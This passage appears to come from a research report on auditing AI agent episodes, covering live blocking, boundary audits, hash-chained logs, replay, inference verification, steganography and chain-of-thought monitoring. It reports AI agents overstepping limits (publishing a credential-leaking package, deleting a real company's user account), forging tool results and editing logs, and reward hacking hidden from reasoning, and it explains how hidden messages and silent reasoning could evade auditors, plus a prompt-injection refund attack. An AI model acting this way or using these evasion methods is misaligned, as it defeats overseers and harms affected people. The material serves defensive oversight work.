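Deleting a published package does not undo all of its effects. PyPI deleted this one quickly, but could not recover the login details that had already leaked. Even an instant audit at the end of the run would have come too late. Shorter episodes would have given auditors a much better chance of stopping it, because the plan was in the log for more than 1,300 actions before the model carried it out. If the run had gone the same way in episodes of 200 actions, at least six audits would have taken place before publication.

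In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 left less time for an audit. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name. Fewer than 100 actions later, it had downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, read their data and deleted one user's account from the live system. If episodes had been 200 actions long, the discovery and the deletion would have fallen in the same one, with no audit between them. Anthropic could not have made a staging copy of another company's database either. It could only have held back the request to delete the account. After the deletion, any repair depended on the other company's backups.

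### Why Anthropic added live blocking

Before July, Anthropic watched only some high-risk evaluations in real time. In August, it wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, a later review could reveal the harm but not prevent it. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and introduced its live-blocking classifier. It also asked outside testers to monitor their runs continuously, using a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and ends it if the model crosses them.

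Preventing a package upload or an account deletion is far more useful than explaining it well the next day, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the new classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. But a live checker also interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic does not use its ordinary cyber classifiers in these evaluations because they flag too much when the task is to carry out an attack.

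Blocking also gives the agent feedback. When Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run with a different live checker, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action. During training, a model could gradually learn which attempts get through, so Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. An audit at the end gives the agent no such feedback while it works, and it can also find what the live checker let through if the log is complete. Even operators who audit every episode in full have good reason to use live blocking for irreversible effects and disclosures, and to rely on the audit for misconduct that builds up slowly.

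### Auditing at the boundary

Operators can also audit the log so far at the moment when an agent is about to affect the outside world. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, a paper from October, define this precisely. The auditor receives

U = ⟨I, P, b⟩,

where I is the initial context, including the user's request and the agent's permissions, P is the record of everything before the pending action except the agent's reasoning text, and b is the pending action in full. The auditor must answer "pass" or "block" without seeing the result of b or anything later. An action needs this check if it could affect another system or person, leave a lasting change, or deliver a final result. Actions that only read do not.

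Liu and colleagues tested the idea on prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to steer an agent by planting text in material it reads. In one attack, on a shop's agent that was checking refunds, the attacker planted a false report that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and paid out another $3,612.59. The steps look like careful work unless a reviewer traces the agent's reason for paying back to the planted text.

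Their method breaks the pending action into parts, such as the payee, the amount and the decision to pay, and traces each part to the text it came from. A language model makes the judgements, and ordinary code checks that the passages it cites exist. The method blocks the action if two conditions are met. First, text that an outsider could have written has changed an important part of the action without support from the user's request. Second, that text either steered the agent improperly or conflicts with other evidence.

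The test set paired 479 attacked runs with harmless runs of the same tasks and contained 3,112 pending actions. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditing model, the method blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6 to 8% of the others. The strongest rival method using the same model blocked 44 to 47% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 16 to 33% of the others. With GPT-5.5, the new method blocked 89% of the harmful actions in runs by the coding agent Claude Code but only 68% in runs by Codex, and its false block rate rose to 22% and 14%, respectively.

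At a false-block rate of 7% per action, an agent that takes ten legitimate actions with outside effects has about a 52% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. The harmless runs in the test were shorter than that. With Claude Sonnet 5, the method interrupted 5 to 7% of the harmless runs that contained an outside action or a lasting change, and withheld the finished result in 8 to 14% of all harmless runs.

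Boundary auditing gives the auditor some of the hindsight that live blocking lacks. If the web-service agent copies a customer file at call 60 and tries to send it outside the company at call 140, the auditor sees both calls before the file leaves. But the auditor may have to read the same material repeatedly. If five outside effects are spaced evenly through a 500,000-token log, with the last at the end, reading the full log so far before each one adds up to 1.5 million tokens.

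Liu and colleagues measured decisions on recorded runs, so they do not know how an agent would have responded to a block. They also left out attacks aimed at the auditor. Their method looks for an outsider's influence, but in the PyPI run the model itself came up with the plan to publish the package, so a search for planted instructions might have found no reason to block it.

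## Keeping a log that is complete and unaltered

If the web-service agent copied the customer table and the log doesn't show it, an auditor who carefully reads the whole log will still find nothing wrong. Operators have to decide before the episode starts what to record, because they can't recover most of the missing information afterwards.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, considered what an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent's mistake. They identified three kinds of information: records of what the agent did, including its reasoning text; documentation of the system; and details of its tools. For a full audit, the log needs five layers:

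| Layer | Example from the web-service run | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | The instruction to repair the service, and the model's version | Whether anyone asked for what the agent did |
| Reasoning text | The agent's reason for opening the customer table | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The exact command and the error message it produced | Which file or record the agent touched |
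| Network traffic | Every connection to an outside address | Data sent by a script that the agent left running |
| System state before and after | Copies of the disk and the database | Changes that never appeared in the transcript |

The prompts must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began raising the same political topic in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt. A log without that prompt would have contained the strange answers but not their cause. Ezell and colleagues also describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around the model does not pass all the error messages to it. To recognise that kind of failure, an auditor needs the tool's full output and the part that reached the model.

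An agent's reasoning text is often the quickest guide to its aims, but it is also the layer of the log that the model controls most. The auditor can check it against the other layers.

### Writing the log outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence against it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed HarnessAudit, a framework for testing agents, to take its evidence from channels the agents cannot manipulate. Before a run, it sets up imitation services, such as a clinic's patient database, and a hidden list of the tools and records each agent may use. During the run, it logs every tool call, file or record access, message between agents and change of state. It also copies the environment before and after the run. It loads the hidden rules only after the agents have stopped, so they cannot read the rules or adjust their behaviour to a score.

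Each entry has a time, a running number and the identity of the agent. HarnessAudit adds entries to the end of a file and doesn't rewrite earlier ones. It also keeps the final database or files, so a second auditor can examine the run without repeating it. One check compares the arguments of each tool call with the records the agent was allowed to touch. A log of tool names alone would not show that an agent had broken the rules by using the right tool on the wrong customer's record.

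For the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, HarnessAudit builds its record from session files that those products write themselves. An agent that can run any command on the machine storing these files may be able to change them before HarnessAudit collects them. Operators can avoid this by sending each entry to a separate machine as soon as it is created.

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed the value of this separation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach inside their containers. The changes did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by another mechanism. Some agents realised this, and one wrote that the log it could reach was "Not source of truth".

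### Hash chains

A separate machine also has administrators, and an intruder who gains their powers can rewrite the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. Starting from h(0) = 0, the recorder calculates a hash for each entry that also covers the previous hash:

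h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i).

Suppose that the web-service log has three entries and that somebody later changes the second to hide the copying of the customer table. With invented hashes of four characters, the result might be:

| i | Original entry | Original h(i) | Altered entry | New h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the error log | 7c1e | Read the error log | 7c1e |
| 2 | Copy the customer table | 93b4 | Copy the settings file | 1f88 |
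| 3 | Restart the payment program | e05a | Restart the payment program | 4d27 |

Entry 3 is the same in both versions, but its hash differs because h(2) is part of the calculation. An auditor who already holds the hash e05a recalculates the chain, gets 4d27 and knows that somebody has changed the log. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries would also change the final hash.

This works only if the auditor received e05a before the change and kept it out of the intruder's reach. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and the forged chain will be as consistent as the original. Entries added since the auditor last received a hash have no protection, so the recorder should send the auditor hashes often. A real hash usually takes only a few dozen bytes.

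The chain proves that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the hash, but not that they were true when the recorder wrote them. If the recorder wrote "Copy the settings file" when the agent copied the customer table, the chain would preserve the false entry. It also doesn't reveal events that the recorder did not capture.

### Replaying the machine

Replay can expose some false entries. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) presents a method that lets a customer, Alice, check that Bob has run her software faithfully on his computer, without having to trust him or the computer.

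The software runs in a virtual machine (a computer simulated by another program) that keeps a hash chain of all the messages the software sends and receives. The virtual machine attaches a signed copy of the latest hash to every outgoing message, so Bob cannot later present a different log. It also records events that the software's initial state does not determine, such as the exact point at which a network message interrupted the software. To audit Bob, Alice starts a trusted copy of the software from the same initial state and feeds it the recorded inputs at the same points. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, Bob's machine did not run the agreed software correctly.

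Haeberlen and colleagues tested the method on cheating in Counter-Strike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats and found that replay would expose every one, although cheaters might be able to rebuild 22 of them to avoid detection. Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and produced about 148 MB of compressed log per hour. Replaying a log covering 2,216 seconds took 1,977 seconds, nearly as long as the original run. The prototype could use only one processor core, and replay across several cores has substantially more overhead.

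For an AI agent, the auditor could treat the model's text as a recorded input and rerun the commands. But replay accepts any input in the log, so a Counter-Strike player could pass the audit by feeding false mouse movements into the machine from outside. Replay also repeats anything the software permits, so Haeberlen and colleagues had to disable software installation during the game. Otherwise, the replay would install the cheat again and find no discrepancy.

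The web-service agent has to change software to do its job, so a replay would reproduce its misconduct without flagging it. The auditor could still inspect the replay with analysis tools that are too slow for a live system, such as taint tracking, which follows data from an untrusted source through a program to see where it ends up.

### Checking the model's own text

An auditor may also want to know whether the model named in the log wrote the text attributed to it. The auditor can give the model the same input again and compare the outputs, but these may differ even if the log is accurate. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. If the log includes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, the auditor can reproduce those choices.

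The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which token it chooses, after which the texts diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same input with random choice switched off.

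The order of the additions changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in batches. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which explains that batch size varies with demand and affects the calculation. Engineers can write software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, but an early version processed about 20% less text in the same time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which the system generates text normally, verifies it and rolls back if it finds a mismatch.

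*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that operators can often leave the software unchanged and record the conditions it runs under. Outputs were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, model's number format, division of work between chips and batch size were all the same. Only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the log needs one extra whole number for each step of the calculation. The text of the other requests in the batch did not affect the output, so an auditor does not need to see other customers' data.

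The exceptions were some models in compressed formats, for which certain software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current agents.

Where an exact match is impractical, an auditor can measure how far the recorded text departs from what the model should have written. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the software chooses the token i with the highest value of

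ℓ(i) + T · g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the model's score for the token, T sets the amount of randomness and g(i) is noise generated from the seed. The auditor recalculates these values and subtracts the recorded token's value from the highest one. The difference is zero if the two agree, usually small if rounding tipped the choice, and large if the model was unlikely to have written that token. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. But it averages over many tokens, so it is better at detecting the wrong model or settings than a change to a few words.

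Checking existing text is also faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* puts the usual speedup at three to ten times. Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days.

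None of these checks verifies the recorded input. If a tool result in the log is false, the model will react to it the same way when the auditor reruns the model.

### Altered results in OpenAI's transcripts

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident put false tool results into their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". By July 11, agents could make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another.

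The true number is probably higher. The AI classifier that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the main message board. All the cases the investigators saw were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but acknowledged that a good enough forgery might leave no trace. They thought such undetected forgeries were unlikely, because they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate quality as well.

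A hash chain would not have exposed the false results, since they were already false when they reached the recorder. But the transcripts showed the agents' preparations and their reasoning, in which some celebrated their success. An auditor who reads the whole log has a good chance of noticing the preparations, and should then distrust every later result. Records of the system's state can also help. In one test, the command should also have created a file, but no file appeared, so comparing the disk before and after would have contradicted the transcript.

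Most of the transcripts also lacked a little activity, partly because the containers sometimes reset and lost recent records. To estimate the gap, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had sent them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That was enough to reconstruct the attack but would be too little for a gate. If a log lacked 10% of the web-service agent's 200 calls, the auditor would have to clear the episode without seeing 20 of them.

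### Storage, privacy and legal duties

The web-service transcript is text and would fill only two or three megabytes before compression, but copies of a machine's state are much larger. Haeberlen and colleagues tested a database server on a machine with only 512 MB of memory, saving its state every five minutes. Each copy of the memory took about 530 MB, which adds up to more than 6 GB an hour. Saving only what has changed makes the copies smaller. For an audit of a short episode, one copy at the start and one at the end may be enough, provided that the log records everything in between.

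A complete log contains everything sensitive the agent has seen, such as customer records and passwords. Operators can restrict who reads it, but sometimes they have to show part of it to an outsider. Haeberlen and colleagues used a hash tree for this. The recorder hashes each piece of the saved state, then hashes those hashes together in groups until only one hash remains. An investigator can then verify one piece against the final hash without seeing the other pieces.

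A similar technique allows operators to delete personal data later. In the hash chain that Haeberlen and colleagues used, h(i) covers a hash of the entry's content instead of the content. Operators can therefore erase a customer's details, keep the hash and still verify the chain. If the erased content was short, such as a phone number, somebody could recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, the recorder can add random characters to the content before hashing it, and the operators can erase those as well.

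Companies have their own secrets to protect. OpenAI gave the outside investigators unredacted transcripts but let them include no more than thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning text in their published report. Public databases of AI incidents usually contain no reasoning text, because companies contribute voluntarily. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organisations using their agents keep such material and give it to investigators on request.

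The gate uses the log only until the audit is finished, but if operators delete it then, nobody can go back to it to find and correct the auditor's mistakes. Anthropic could not have found its 2026 incidents if it had deleted its transcripts after a few days. But longer storage gives thieves more time to steal the data, so operators might keep the actions and hashes longer than the customer records.

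Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that repairs an ordinary company's website would not normally be high-risk.

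These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or requires anyone to read the whole log before the system acts again.

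## Information hidden in the log

An auditor can read every line of a complete, unaltered log and still miss something important. Suppose the web-service agent intends to leak the customer table. It could encode the database password in the wording of its maintenance notes for another agent to decode. It could plan the leak without writing the plan down. Or it could write, in clear English, that it is copying the table as a routine backup. The false explanation is the simplest method because it only requires the auditor to believe it, whereas the coded message needs a recipient who can decode it and the unwritten plan needs a model that can work it out without notes.

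### Messages in innocent text

Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data so that nobody notices it. Gustavus Simmons set out the standard version of the problem in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1983). Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden passes on their messages but reads them first, and he would end the correspondence if he saw an obvious cipher. The prisoners suspect that he will forge messages, so they attach codes to prove that theirs are genuine. Simmons pointed out that if several codes are valid for the same message, the choice among them can carry a second message. The warden sees an innocent text with a valid code and has no reason to stop it.

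An auditor is in much the same position as the warden, because both permit something on the grounds that they can read it all. Christian Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998) defines how well a message can hide from such a reader. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. The relative entropy between the two is

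D = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Cachin proved that an auditor who never flags an innocent text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts with hidden messages. If D is 1, for instance, the auditor misses at least half.

If D is zero, every possible text is as likely with a hidden message as without one. An auditor who flags 1% of innocent logs will then also flag 1% of logs with hidden messages, which is no better than picking logs at random. Neither more time nor a faster computer would help, because the text contains no evidence either way. The auditor would need information from outside the text, such as the key to the code.

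An agent can hide information in its choice of words. If it could equally naturally write that it "fixed", "repaired", "corrected" or "resolved" a fault, its choice among the four carries two bits. A random 12-character password contains about 79 bits, so forty such choices would be enough to send it. Most sentences leave less freedom. If one word is right 97% of the time and three alternatives are right 1% of the time each, the choice carries only about a quarter of a bit on average, unless the agent uses the rare words suspiciously often.

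An encrypted message looks random, so an agent encoding one would use each of the four words a quarter of the time, as an innocent agent would, and D would be zero. With a clumsier code, it might write "fixed" 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. D is then about 0.07 bits per choice, which is too little to notice in one sentence. Over 100 independent choices, it adds up to about 7.2 bits, enough to detect by counting. An auditor who raises the alarm at 36 or more uses of "fixed" would catch this agent about 82% of the time and accuse an innocent one about 1% of the time. A full audit is therefore better than a sample at detecting imperfect codes, though it has no advantage when the code is perfect.

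To reach zero, the sender must know exactly how often an innocent writer would choose each word. Nobody knows this about a person, but the software that runs a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, so a program that controlled the final choice could in principle match those probabilities. The model doesn't usually control that choice, because the software around it draws each token at random. To send a message, the model would have to shift the probabilities. An auditor could in theory detect the shift by comparing them with those of a copy known to be honest, but nobody knows how to certify that a copy is honest.

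### Recipients

A coded message in the log has an effect only if a recipient reads it. A later episode could use it to continue an unfinished plan, and a parallel copy could use it to coordinate. An auditing model that knew the code might agree to clear the episode. If the operators publish the agent's work, for example on the company's status page, an outsider could also read the message.

The agent can even leave hidden messages for itself within the episode, because it reads its own earlier text before each new step. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to write their working steps in a form that a human reader would not understand, and the models got better answers by using those steps.

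In every other case, operators can limit the message by limiting what the recipient sees. They know exactly which files and notes they pass on to the next episode, though they may not be able to tell whether a 500,000-token log contains a hidden password. If they pass on nothing, a later agent can't receive the message, however good the code. This is a firmer protection than detection because it works even when D is zero. Operators also have a reason to choose an auditing model from a different developer, since it is less likely than a copy of the agent to share a code with the agent.

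### Three defences and their costs

When text has to be passed on, operators can first have another model paraphrase it, which removes most codes that depend on word choice. Roger and Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best codes they had built to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a two-kilobyte handover note could carry 6 bits, enough to select one of 64 prearranged signals but far too little for a password. A paraphrased copy of the whole web-service transcript, at two or three megabytes, could still carry close to a kilobyte of hidden data, enough for dozens of passwords.

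Those figures come from codes that two researchers built in 2023. A newer model might find a code that depends on the order of facts or on which facts the note includes. Paraphrasing also introduces mistakes. It could break a command, a file name or a configuration setting, so these have to go through unchanged. The auditor should also read the original, because the paraphraser may have removed something odd.

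A fixed format limits how much information an agent can pass on. If the handover form has five yes-or-no boxes and one field with eight options, it can carry at most 5 + 3 = 8 bits, whatever code the agent uses. The agent could still use all 8 bits for a hidden message, but the operators know the maximum before they run it. However, the next agent can't learn anything from the form that its designer didn't anticipate. If an agent discovers an unusual fault and the form has no box for it, the next agent will have to use part of its episode to find the fault again.

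The last defence is to check that the text matches what the model would have produced. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, an auditor recalculates each token from the recorded input and random seed, which leaves little freedom for anyone who interferes with the choice of tokens. The 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* applied the idea to an intruder who controls a company's server and smuggles the model out piece by piece in ordinary-looking answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5%, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The company has to keep the seeds and pay for the recalculation.

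This check protects against people and programs that tamper with the model's output. It does little against a model that hides messages itself, because the recalculation uses the same model and so produces the same text, including the hidden message.

### How well models can conceal information

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) found that the models it tested could not pass even short hidden messages under ordinary conditions without a monitor noticing. They could succeed if they had a private workspace that the monitor didn't read and a chance to agree on a code. The models also showed some ability to encode their reasoning on simple problems, but rarely managed to disguise it as work on something else.

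If the full log includes all the text the model wrote, the model has no private workspace. But it could use unwritten reasoning instead, and the models in these tests are now well over a year old.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures how well models can control the appearance of their reasoning text. Its test suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an established benchmark with a harmless instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it all in lower case. A model that cannot follow such an instruction would probably also struggle to keep incriminating content out of its reasoning. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were not following the instruction, but still did not correct this.

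These results favour the auditor of a long log, who needs to catch only one slip. If an agent had a 15.4% chance of controlling each stretch of reasoning, and the chances were independent, it would control three stretches in a row about once in 270 attempts. OpenAI also found that control fell as models reasoned for longer and rose slightly when they were told that someone was monitoring them. But the tests used following an arbitrary style rule as a stand-in for hiding a plan, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could overstate or understate the ability to hide one.

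Less reassuringly, Cheng (2026) later reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning text than any other model current at the time. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. An auditor who relies on a model's reasoning should therefore test that model rather than assume it resembles the average.

In November, the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. The earlier OpenAI work had found the opposite in one small model, whose control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. So the effect seems to depend on the model and the training, and a low score today is weak evidence about the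 next version. Pachocki and colleagues also found that models can work out more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. They regard their measures of both abilities as imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent.

### Reasoning that is never written down

Models write reasoning text because they can get only so far in a single step of computation, a limit called depth. To get further, a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back at the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this text to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. If a plan requires more depth than the model has, some of the plan has to appear in the text, where an auditor can find it.

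Reasoning text is unusually valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that the reasoning monitor it now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). This is plausible because many of the agents discussed their message board openly, but OpenAI made the judgement in hindsight.

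Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this evidence might not last, calling it "a new and fragile opportunity". A developer can make a model more capable by letting it do more of its thinking internally, and the model then needs to write less. In the extreme case, called neuralese, the model reasons at length in a form people cannot read.

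In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes its next token. According to Hashim, this alarmed safety researchers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded. He did not deny the report but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But depth only limits how many operations a model can do in sequence, and a better-trained model may do more with the same number.

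Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The trend toward less monitorable reasoning therefore does not depend on one company's choice of architecture. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

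If an agent plans silently, the auditor can still read the rest of the log. The web-service agent cannot copy the customer table without a tool call, and the log will record that call with its arguments and result, but not the agent's reason for making it. The reason hardly matters if the copy is plainly forbidden. If the copy could be a sensible backup, the auditor has to infer the agent's purpose from what it did next, and the episode may have ended before the agent did anything with the copy. Silent planning therefore harms audits most when misconduct is spread over several episodes that each look innocent. Operators can respond by tightening permissions so that auditors need to know the agent's motive for fewer actions, but this also forbids some useful work.

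### How training can make reasoning text less honest

A developer who finds misconduct in a model's reasoning will naturally be tempted to penalise that reasoning in training. Google once did this by accident in a small training run. It meant to penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly, but it also applied the penalty to the reasoning text.

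Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of the run, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the finished solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor reading the reasoning could therefore have found about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start, but only about 64 by the end. An auditor who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had actually grown.

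In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that the penalty made such mentions disappear in the other run, although it comes from only two small runs, neither of which produced a model for release.

The audit scheme could easily repeat the accident. A company that audits every episode will collect thousands of verdicts, which look like good training data. If the auditor reached those verdicts partly by reading the reasoning text, training on them rewards agents for leaving incriminating thoughts out of it. The company would see more clean audits but could not tell whether its agents had improved. It can avoid the most direct form of this problem by keeping the verdicts out of training, or by training only on verdicts that a second auditor reached without seeing the reasoning.

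Even that may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule adds G to the agent's expected reward, the monitor catches the violation with probability p, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule pays whenever

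G > p · F.

Suppose the agent gains G = 10 by breaking a rule, the penalty is F = 50, and the chance of being caught is p = 0.3. The expected penalty is 15, so the agent does better by obeying the rule. If training makes the agent harder to catch and p falls to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the agent does better by breaking it. More training has then made the agent less safe, even though the rule and the penalty haven't changed.

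Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. For example, two agents might reach a point where the next useful step may be forbidden. One examines the evidence, concludes that the step is forbidden and stops. The other convinces itself that the rule does not apply, takes the step and completes the task. If the monitor misses the violation, training reinforces everything that led to the reward, including the bad argument.

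The result is plain text that misleads without containing a deliberate lie. The agent's stated reason may really be what it acted on, so an auditor who looks for a contradiction between its words and actions will not find one. Anthropic's assessment of its four security incidents describes models that reasoned this way and kept discounting evidence that they were on the real internet. Baum's argument is one explanation of how a model could learn to reason like that, but it is an analysis of incentives and does not show that training caused those incidents. An auditor has to check whether the evidence available to the agent supported its conclusion. That takes longer than checking that the agent gave a reason, and persuasive reasoning can convince an auditing model too.

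### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Any reasoning that doesn't appear in the text must be somewhere in these numbers, so an auditor who could read them would not depend on the text. Researchers call reading the activations white-box monitoring, as opposed to black-box monitoring of what the model writes and does.

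Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In a December update, Lindsey explains why the team has turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, and investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. There has been better progress on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

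The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool, shows which concepts a model is representing at a middle layer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might represent "France" before writing "Paris", although "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how a small change in one set of quantities affects another. Here, it describes how a change in the activations affects what the model goes on to write. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the average to translate activations into words.

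Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mainly discards clusters that give poor readings. The new lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

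An auditor would need access to the activations, which take a lot of space to store. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number would produce 2 megabytes per token, or a terabyte for the web-service log of 500,000 tokens. Keeping only the tokens and running the model over them again when the auditor wants to look takes less space, and Cankaya's work on exact reproduction suggests this is often feasible. But then the operators have to keep that exact model until the audit is over. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched both organisations' reports and found no mention of anyone examining the model's internal activity.

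Better access might not have resolved much. Smith and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, and the Hugging Face incident involved all three. Auditors also have no known correct answers against which to check a reading of a model's thoughts. If a tool indicates that an agent was thinking about concealment at call 60, the auditor cannot ask the agent to confirm it, and the same internal pattern might appear when a model is thinking about how to prevent concealment.

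Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they can still help an auditor decide where to look. If a tool gives a suspicious reading at call 60, the auditor has good reason to examine what the agent copied there, or to re-run the model from that point with the evidence changed. An unremarkable reading doesn't justify skipping the call, because the tool may have missed an important thought.

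## What a full audit costs compared with the run

The audit ratio is the money, computation or time used to audit an episode divided by the amount used to run it. The three ratios can differ widely for the same episode. The money required determines whether an operator can afford the scheme. Computation matters most to an AI developer with a fixed supply of chips, because chips used for auditing aren't available for other work. The time an audit takes determines how long the agent has to wait before acting again.

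Suppose that an episode lasts one hour, its audit lasts R hours, and nothing may overlap. Each round then takes 1 + R hours, so the agent works for a fraction

1/(1 + R)

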